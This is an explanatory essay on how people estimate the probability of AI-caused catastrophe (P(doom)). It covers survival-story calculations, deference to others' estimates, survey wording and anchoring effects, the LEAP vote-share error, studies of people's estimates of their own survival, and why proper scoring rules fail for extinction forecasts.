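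Any one of these is enough, so humanity is lost only if all four fail. The calculation multiplies the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The paper works through five imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | P(doom) |
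|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"Doom" here covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. Carlsmith's estimate covers only the period up to 2070, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

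The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and differ by a factor of about three. The paper makes another error in an example where each of four safeguards has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. It puts P(doom) between 24% and 81%, but the lower end should be 32% (0.75 to the fourth power).

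Neither slip affects the main argument, which is that a low P(doom) requires a lot of confidence. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep P(doom) below 5%, this person must believe that alignment or oversight would then have more than a 75% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues think that the difficulties facing each safeguard make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and that P(doom) is at least 5%.

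This method pushes estimates up because it counts every unlisted way of surviving as doom. If the moderate optimist thinks of a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, suggests that there might be many superhuman AI systems and that the well-behaved ones might restrain the rest, a safeguard the earlier paper neglected. He thinks the survival method gives an upper bound and a chain like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, and he recommends using both.

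The starting assumption may affect the number too. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), observes that most debates assume humanity will continue and look for ways it could end, while the survival method assumes humanity will be destroyed and looks for ways it could survive. A reader who doubts every story will therefore be reassured by the first approach and alarmed by the second. But middling probabilities can push the number down as well as up. The survival method also multiplies probabilities, so someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance of failing and keeps adding safeguards will eventually get a P(doom) close to zero.

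A third way of counting is to list separate routes to catastrophe and add up their probabilities. Small overestimates then accumulate. If ten routes have a 1% chance each and a person writes 3% for each, the total is 30% instead of 10%. The forum writer TFD calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, and adds that people rarely do the sum and instead say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, leaving the listener to imagine a large total.

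In their reply to Dung, Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their figure is an upper bound, but doubted that it is far too high. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. Such a list is never complete, they argued, but it would be strange if the real reason weren't on it. The comparison is too favorable to them, because people have often seen friends miss parties but have never seen a civilization deal with extremely powerful AI, so an unlisted reason is much more likely with AI.

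Another critic, Svarc, disputed the figures for alignment in *Defending Alignment*. Svarc pointed out that nation-states also have conflicting goals and want power, and that this alone does not show they will destroy humanity. An AI system, Svarc argued, might want some power without being willing to do anything to get it. Cappelen and colleagues answered that states restrain each other because each can hurt the other, whereas people may have no way to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. Their method cannot settle this disagreement, but it does show how much the answer matters to the estimate. If someone more optimistic about alignment raised its probability from 50% to 80%, P(doom) would fall from 21.6% to 8.6%.

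The upper and lower bounds are only as reliable as the figures used to calculate them. The strong optimist's upper bound of 0.01% is far below Carlsmith's lower bound of 5%, which shows only that they disagree. Comparing the bounds is more useful when one person uses both methods for the same outcome and deadline. If their lower bound is above their upper bound, some of their answers contradict each other.

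### Moving toward other people's estimates

After reaching a number of their own, people have to decide how much weight to give to those who disagree. Forecasters often call an estimate based on a person's own reasoning an inside view and one that also allows for other people's opinions an all-things-considered view, though the two can differ widely.

A writer who took part in a public debate about AI doom in 2025 published both his inside view and his adjusted estimate that year, and did so again in 2026. For his inside view, he used the survival method with 11 safeguards. Each was a claim that, if true, would mean doom does not happen, such as that AGI is not coming soon or that people will solve alignment. In 2025 this method gave him 37.5%, which seemed much too high to him, so he made several downward adjustments and finished at 3.38%. This lowered his odds of doom from 3:5 to about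 1:29.

A year later his inside view had risen to 42.22%, and his final figure to 17.42%. He had changed his mind about three adjustments:

- **Failed prophecies.** He had lowered his estimate because people have often predicted the end of the world and it has never come. He now thought that most of those prophets knew little about the science involved, so they were a poor comparison for AI researchers warning about AI. He also argued that the absence of past extinctions proves little, because nobody would be here to notice one.
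- **The silence of insiders.** He had assumed that AI developers and government officials would speak up if they saw serious danger. He now considered this naive, since people can miss a risk or keep quiet about it. The insiders were no longer silent anyway. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for the US government to help pace progress.
- **Superforecasters.** He still gave weight to their views, but reduced it from 80% to 60%, partly because they had badly underestimated AI progress in the past.

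The superforecasters' median was a 0.88% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. His new estimate is a weighted average:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If he had applied this formula to the previous year's 37.5%, he would have got 15.5%. So about 12 points of the 14-point rise in his estimate came from the change in method, and only about 2 from anything he had learned about AI and the 11 claims.

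He admitted that the 60% was largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged in a different way. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to estimates close to zero. With the same two numbers and weights, that method gives 4.9% instead of 17.42%. Probability theory does not determine which average a person should use, so readers should not take the decimals in his figure seriously. The two inputs also do not describe quite the same event, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much less severe than doom.

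Geoffrey Hinton has described making a similar adjustment without a formula. His own judgment would put the risk above 50%, but he gives a figure of 10% to 20% to account for other well-informed people who think it is much lower. If their estimate were 1%, a weighted average of 1% and 50% would equal 15% with about 70% of the weight on their estimate.

Carlsmith changed his estimate much less, moving only somewhat toward the 1% that superforecasters reached after reviewing his report. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their skill at long-range questions was unproven, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He had also warned in the report that his friends and colleagues were "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about AI, which is a reason to listen to outsiders.

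Deferring to others is sensible when they know something you don't, but it makes published figures harder to combine. A reader who takes Hinton's 10% to 20% as his independent judgment, and then lowers it because skeptics disagree, counts the skeptics twice, because Hinton's figure already takes their views into account. People who publish an estimate would help readers by also giving their inside view, the estimate they would give before adjusting for what others think.

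### Gut feeling

Hinton's remark that anyone who gives such a number is reporting a gut feeling also applies to calculated numbers. Carlsmith introduces each of his six figures with "I'm going to say". The 42.22% is the product of guesses about 11 claims, and raising one of those guesses from 90% to 95% would change the result to 44.6%.

In a BBC interview, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (quoted in Tim Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). Both remarks can be true, because a person may have good reason to reject 0.001% and 99% but no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 20%.

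A direct guess avoids the errors that come with long chains of reasoning, and it can include considerations that fit none of the steps. But other people can do very little with it. If two people say 5% and 30% and neither can explain why, they can't work out where they disagree. Kokotajlo's review suggests guessing the answer first, then working it out in steps and comparing the two. If the results are 65% and 44%, the person has either left something out of the steps or misjudged one of the estimates, and can try to find out which.

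### Whether the result deserves a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these methods can justify a figure that governments should act on. They first made the argument in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and reissued it in October 2026 because P(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and that readers should do the same for AI.

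Narayanan and Kapoor consider three things that could support an estimate. One is past frequency. AI has never caused an extinction, so a forecaster would have to count similar events instead. To estimate the chance that a country leaves the eurozone, for example, a forecaster might count withdrawals from other international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

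Theory can sometimes take the place of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact by combining physics with observations. No comparable theory describes how AI systems will develop or how societies will respond. Carlsmith's six steps are not such a theory, because he had to supply every probability himself.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a forecaster's success with ordinary questions does not establish skill at predicting unique or very rare events. A good record on hundreds of elections and price changes would not show whether the forecaster's probability of extinction should be 0.1% or 10%.

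They are largely right on all three points. Harford describes a partial way around the last problem, a new project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Its AI forecasters predict losses from AI ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and the results may be some evidence about the larger ones. But a forecaster who is excellent at predicting financial damage could still be wrong about extinction, which might happen in a completely different way.

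Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom, for example by preventing companies from releasing AI models openly, on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to such forecasting as research, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. They also accept that forecasting may help companies and other private decision makers. Someone deciding how much to save does not have to justify the decision to the public, so this part of the argument does not apply to them, but the weakness of the evidence is still relevant.

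Harford is more concerned with what people do with the figures. Some forecasts are small talk, like a prediction about the football, while others attract attention or build a reputation. He retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. The king asked when the astrologer would die, and the astrologer saved himself by answering that he would die three days before the king. A stated probability can likewise serve a purpose other than accuracy.

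An accurate number may still not help. Harford describes a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form computers would take. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have missed the shift from mainframes to laptops and game consoles. He asks whether exchanging P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI or preventing a disaster. Someone planning their own life faces the same problem when a single percentage covers sudden death, slow collapse and survival under AI rule, which call for different preparations.

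The usual answer to these objections is that people have to act anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often work with rough, disputed probabilities from expert judgment, and the paper argues that they have no alternative when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. For example, a 30-year-old who refuses to put a number on AI risk still has to decide whether to pay into a pension.

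The paper's name comes from the principle that a bigger possible disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. Taken too far, this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough catastrophe, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. The paper replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This will not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that those probabilities carry any weight. The reply is more persuasive as a point about consistency, because evidence too poor to support an estimate of 10% is also too poor to support one of 0.001%.

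Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason to be especially wary of very low figures. When experts calculate a probability, the result holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the strong optimist's 0.01% is flawed, and a 5% chance of doom if it is, the estimate rises to about 0.5%, fifty times the original figure. The same correction lowers the pessimist's 66% only to 60%. Anyone who dismisses the risk as negligible therefore needs to be very sure of the argument as well as the numbers in it.

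None of this requires a precise estimate. If someone would make the same choice at 2% and at 20%, they don't need to narrow the range further. If their choice would change at 5%, they only need to know whether their probability is above or below 5%, though they may not be able to tell.

Carlsmith gave numbers partly to make disagreement more productive. The superforecasters' review bears him out, because their estimates for each step show how much of the argument they agreed on, which calling the risk "significant" or "small" would have hidden. They gave the first three steps 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than his figures, so they thought powerful AI that is hard to align was more likely than he did. They gave the last three steps 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower than his. The biggest difference was over whether AI systems that had already done $1 trillion of damage would go on to take power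 from nearly everyone, which he put at 40% and they put at 5%. They also disagreed about whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics.

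## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Carlsmith and Hinton chose what their numbers would refer to and how to express them, but survey respondents have to fit their beliefs to someone else's question. Changing the wording of that question can greatly change their answers.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a survey of 912 college graduates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it alongside a long forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and published the tournament's results in 2023. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

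In a follow-up survey, the institute asked the same sample the question in another form. It first showed people ten reference probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. People then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for extinction by 2100 had fallen from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000.

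The likely explanation is anchoring. A person who has no settled number starts from whatever figure is at hand and doesn't move far enough away from it. A request for a percentage brings to mind whole numbers from 1 to 99, and even 1% is a substantial risk. A list of examples that runs to 1 in 10 million makes very small probabilities seem normal. Everyday experience may add to the effect, because people see percentages in election forecasts and "1 in X" in lotteries.

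The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which had the larger effect. To separate the two effects, a researcher could show one group the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and ask another group for a "1 in X" answer alongside examples of common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

People can also misread the "1 in X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Some of the graduates may have written a large X because they thought the danger was large, though there is no direct evidence of this.

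There is little reason to treat either answer as what the graduates really believed. Taken literally, the second means that lightning is 50 times more likely to kill a given person than humanity is to die out by 2100. If told this, some people would stand by their answer, and others would be startled and revise it. Most probably had no belief precise enough to produce the same answer in both formats. The format even changes which group appears more worried. The graduates' percentage answers were higher than the 1% chance of extinction given by the tournament's superforecasters, but their "1 in X" answers were far lower.

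The institute didn't test the "1 in X" version on its experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, was more cautious, saying in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the published figures could be too high or too low. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the institute's plan for later tournaments, lists better methods for such forecasts as one of five research topics.

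The same doubt hangs over surveys of AI researchers, who nearly always answer in percentages. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and accept that a similar effect might have raised their figures somewhat. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons:

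- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%.
- Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if those were also garbled versions of tiny numbers.
- Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates. If meeting other examples of rare events usually cut people's estimates, the ones who had thought longest should have given lower numbers.

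The college graduates are a counterexample to the first point. Their median was also 5%, and the same sample then gave 1 in 15 million. Anchoring requires only that people have no firm number to begin with, not that they start with a tiny one and round it up. Self-selection weakens the third point, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it. The second point is the most persuasive, since a researcher who writes 50% probably doesn't believe the chance is one in a million. However, as research on ordinary death shows, they may not be expressing any belief at all.

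The wording probably affects researchers much less than it affected the graduates. But an effect a thousand times weaker would still divide an estimate by 750, turning 5% into about 1 in 15,000.

### Four versions of the researchers' question

Grace and colleagues tested some of their own wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

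| Cause | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The estimate in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between the groups' answers rather than within any individual's. The groups' answers were inconsistent in the same way in 2022. Naming a cause probably helps people picture the event, which makes it seem more likely.

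The doubling of the median overstates how much the answers differ. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give at least 10%. In the version about control, 51.4% did, while in the other two versions the share was below half but no lower than about 41%. The means differ by only about a fifth.

The 100-year deadline left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either researchers think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or many of them overlooked the deadline. If they overlooked it, dividing their estimate by 100 to get a yearly risk would be meaningless.

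Every respondent also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take the survey partly because of assumptions like this one. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that not every researcher expects such machines, and that almost any answer given under this assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

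His complaint about the assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the survey's high figures. The three extinction questions in the table don't include the assumption, and their means are higher than the fourth question's. That question told respondents to assume powerful AI and covered any extremely bad outcome, yet its median was 5% and its mean only 9%. People seem to have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to the good ones.

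None of the four versions gives a probability of death. The survey did not ask about extinction and disempowerment separately. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the answer concerns literal extinction, and that the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other outcomes when they had the chance.

Wording had an even bigger effect on dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every *task*, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, but the second question followed several about particular jobs, and some people may have thought it required employers to actually adopt the machines. Someone who was 40 in 2026 would be 61 in 2047 and 130 in 2116, so any estimate of personal risk based on one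 of these dates depends on which question was asked.

Answers also depended on whether the question fixed the year or the probability. Researchers who were asked how likely the task milestone was by certain years put the 50% point 34 years away. Those who were asked for the year in which the probability would reach a certain level put it 17 years away.

Reusing a question does not make the answers comparable either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first version in the table for the audience of an event at Harvard University. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. People who attend an event on this subject are likely to be worried already, and AI progressed quickly in the more than two years between the surveys. But the organizers also added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded"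 and asked people to choose a range instead of writing a number. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

### Asking what worries people most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking scientists to forecast catastrophe hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risks. So in the summer of 2024 they asked researchers an open question instead of asking for probabilities: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer.

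Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was mentioned most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The team presented the result to the public in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not".

The data don't support that answer, because a question about one's greatest worry identifies the top concern but doesn't measure the others. A person asked for their biggest health worry might name a bad back, which hurts every day, and still think they have a 10% chance of a fatal heart attack within ten years. Similarly, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could name false information as their greatest worry because they are certain AI is already spreading it. The London result is therefore compatible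 with the 5% median that Grace and colleagues found, but it would also be compatible with a median of 0.01%.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, adding them to existential risk gives 10.0%, almost level with malicious use. That total would be too broad, since some worries about alignment concern ordinary decisions that go wrong. "Malicious use" could include an engineered pandemic, so neither number gives the share of answers about death from AI.

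The open question helps show what comes to mind when nobody has suggested an answer. A survey that asks about extinction prompts people to think about it, whereas the London answers include worries that few survey designers would have listed, such as hype (5.1%). The answers also vary with people's expectations. About 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

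The two teams also disagree about each other's methods. AI Impacts says its survey got responses from 15% of the people it contacted and puts the London figure at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. A low response rate is a reason for caution about who answered, but even if everyone had responded, a question about priorities would not have measured probability.

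### A vote share reported as a probability

A survey question may call for a percentage that is not a probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, was the first report from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI (LEAP). It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid one.

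The institute had instead asked the panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. A predicted share of a vote is different from the probability of an outcome. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognize it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The share of votes she expects for "rapid" is

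0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%

The respondent would answer 27%, and the report would present that as her probability, although it is nearly three times her actual one. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% corresponds to a probability of only about 4%. The vote share equals her probability if she expects every panelist to choose the right scenario, which is a strong assumption about several hundred people judging the state of AI.

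Nobody can now tell what the panelists believed, because some may not have answered the question as written. The scenarios that followed it ran to several pages, and one panelist later said he had misread the question. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped a separate question about AI in schools because too many people misinterpreted it.

The error came to light on an online forum. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted in November 2025, first argued that the slowest scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, which could pull every answer upward. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. He defended the question but agreed that the results should include the words "best matching", and said that the panel would test the effects of framing. An update to the post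 on November 20 added the objection about vote shares. By December 2 the institute had rewritten the sentence to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute asked about votes because they can be counted in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid", and forecasters can't be rewarded for accuracy if nobody can check their forecasts. A comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a longer analysis from that December, adds that asking people about others can reveal opinions they would be embarrassed to admit. These are good reasons to include such a question, but the survey should also have asked experts for their own probabilities.

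The mistake could easily distort estimates of personal risk. The same panel later gave a 5% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. A reader who took the 23% as the probability of rapid progress would multiply the two and get about a 1.2% chance of catastrophe from that scenario. If the experts really believed rapid progress had a 4% chance, the result would be 0.2%.

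### Asking people about their own deaths

For ordinary causes of death, researchers can ask people to estimate their chances of survival and then track who dies. The best-known source is the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed a large sample of older Americans every two years since 1992. In the first round, participants, most of them in their fifties, rated their chances of living to 75 and to 85 on a scale from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certainty).

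In *Evaluation of the Subjective Probabilities of Survival in the Health and Retirement Study* (1995), the economists Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry found that respondents' average estimate of their chances of survival was close to the life tables. Smokers gave themselves lower chances and people whose parents had lived long gave themselves higher ones, consistent with actual differences in mortality. In *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival* (2002), Hurd and McGarry followed the same people to the next interview. Survivors had originally given themselves chances about 50% higher than those who died had. People also lowered their estimates after learning that they had a serious illness.

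Todd Elder later used 15 years of data from the study and found, in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Mortality Expectations* (2013), that people's own forecasts predicted death rates considerably less accurately than life tables did. The forecasts also didn't reflect how the yearly risk of death rises with age. So the answers contain some private knowledge about who is likely to die sooner, along with a lot of noise.

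Part of the noise comes from people's tendency to answer 0, 50 or 100. Many people in their fifties said they were certain to reach 75, though nobody that age can be. Answers of 50% are harder to interpret. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people often say 50% when they have no idea. In later rounds of the retirement study, interviewers asked people who had answered 50% what they meant, and most said they were unsure. When the risk is small, a minority of such answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

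*Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events* (Fischhoff, Parker and colleagues, 2000) analyzed a national survey in which American 15- and 16-year-olds gave the percent chance of various things happening to them. Their answers about most events, such as still being in school, were reasonable. But their average estimate of the chance that they would die within the next year was nearly 20%, when the true figure for their age is below 0.1%. Answers of 50% account for only part of the excess. *Adolescents' Perceived Risk of Dying* (Fischhoff and other colleagues, 2010) found that teenagers who faced more threats, such as an unsafe neighborhood, gave higher estimates, which suggests that they had a sensible idea of who was in more danger even though they greatly overestimated the danger itself.

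Adults' answers also depend on whether the question asks about living or dying. In *Life expectancy as a constructed belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked some people for their chance of living to a given age and others for their chance of dying by it. The two chances should add up to 100%, but the answers about living implied a life seven to nine years longer than the answers about dying.

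### What carries over to AI

The teenagers' answers are the most worrying for anyone who collects estimates of death from AI, because the teenagers were using percentages for a rare event whose true frequency is known, and they overestimated it by a factor of about 200. The college graduates' percentages for extinction would also be too high if the "1 in X" answers were closer to what they believed. An untrained person's "5%" for death from AI may therefore mean little more than that they think it could happen.

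The right correction for such answers could be large, small or in the other direction, so they shouldn't simply be divided by 200. The teenagers overestimated a risk of death whose yearly rate is known for people their age, but nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI. The adults in the retirement study made no such error on average, perhaps because living to 75 is common and familiar. People in their fifties have watched parents and friends grow old and die, but no one has that kind of experience with AI.

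Comparisons between estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves. If the same people answer the same question every year and their estimates double, they have probably become more worried, even if neither number means much alone. The bunching at 50% almost certainly occurs with AI too, and may explain part of the gap between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%. The failure to reflect rising risk with age resembles the researchers' indifference to the 100-year deadline. People seem to answer with a general impression of danger and adjust it very little for the period in question.

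In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) goes further and recommends ways to express uncertainty about AI without probabilities. That may suit a government, but a person comparing AI with other causes of death still needs a number on the same scale as the life table, so it is worth asking for one carefully.

### A model question

A question about personal AI risk could read as follows:

> Imagine 1,000 possible futures for the period from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2036, all equally likely as far as you can tell.
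>
> (a) In how many of them do you die during that time, from any cause?
>
> (b) In how many of them does AI kill you during that time? Count your death if an AI system causes it, or if a person causes it and could not have done so without help from AI. Do not count futures in which AI takes control and you are still alive at the end of 2036.
>
> (c) In how many of the futures you counted in (b) do more than half of all people die?
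>
> If an answer is above 0 but below 1, give it as a number out of 1,000,000.

The outcome is the respondent's own death, so nobody has to guess what share of humanity a catastrophe would kill. The Forecasting Research Institute recently asked separately about catastrophes from any source and catastrophes directly caused by AI, and parts (a) and (b) make the same separation for one person. Part (b) also defines what counts as a cause, because an engineered pandemic could otherwise be classified either way. Part (c) distinguishes respondents who fear extinction from those who mostly fear a smaller attack.

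Calendar dates are better than "within the next decade" because the end of that period moves each time someone repeats the phrase. Most people can imagine ten years ahead, and that period includes the years that many of those warning about advanced AI are worried about.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends whole-number frequencies for risks below 1%, and suggests giving a figure in more than one format. The usual wording, "out of 1,000 people like you", would be misleading here, because extinction kills all 1,000 or none. Asking about 1,000 possible futures avoids this problem. The interviewer should read each answer back in other forms, such as "20 in 1,000, which is 2%, or 1 in 50", and let the person change it. If someone answers 0, 500 or 1,000, the interviewer should also ask whether they mean that number or are just unsure.

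The scale of 1,000 is still an anchor, and letting respondents answer out of a million only partly corrects for this. A survey should therefore ask a random half of its respondents for a plain percentage and compare the two halves to see how much the format affects this group's answers. It could also test the effect of asking about survival instead of death, by asking some randomly chosen respondents in how many futures they are still alive.

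Part (a) is included so that the interviewer can check the answers against life tables. About 28 in 1,000 Americans aged 40 die within ten years. A 40-year-old who answers 48 to part (a) and 20 to part (b) leaves 28 for other causes, which matches the table. If she answers 30 and 20, she leaves only 10. She may be unusually healthy, expect AI to improve medicine, or have forgotten to include AI in her first answer, and the interviewer can ask which. If she answers 200 and 20, she implies an 18% chance of dying from other causes, more than six times the figure in the table. Unless she is seriously ill, she is using small probabilities much as the teenagers did, and her answer of 20 for AI is weak evidence of what she believes.

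## How to reward accurate answers about extinction

Good wording alone doesn't give survey respondents a reason to think hard about a question, because they lose nothing by writing the first number that comes to mind. Forecasting tournaments usually address this by scoring forecasts and paying people for accuracy. That doesn't work for extinction, so researchers have proposed several substitutes.

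### Why honesty pays on an ordinary question

The most common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. The table shows her expected score for each of five probabilities she could report.

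| Chance of rain she reports | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Penalty she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

She does best by reporting the 10% she believes. The same holds for any belief p and any report r, because the expected penalty is

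p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p, so the forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.1 + 0.8r, and her best report would be zero.

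The payment also has to be proportional to the score. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a prize for the winner alone encourages people who are behind to give extreme forecasts near the end and hope to get lucky.

### Why the best report on extinction is zero

If humans go extinct, nobody will be there to pay or collect on a forecast of extinction. The only expected penalty left is for futures where humanity survives. It equals (1 − p)r², where p is the probability the forecaster believes and r is the probability she reports. This penalty is smallest when r is zero, whether she believes the chance is 1% or 90%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) compares this to a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for the answer at the end of the quarter. The respondent gets paid only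 if the firm survives, so she should answer that it certainly will.

Other proper scoring rules fail in the same way. MacKay describes one for rare events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who reports a probability q receives 1 − q whatever happens, and if the earthquake strikes she also receives the logarithm of q, which is a heavy penalty when q is tiny. After extinction nobody can impose the penalty, so she maximizes 1 − q by reporting zero.

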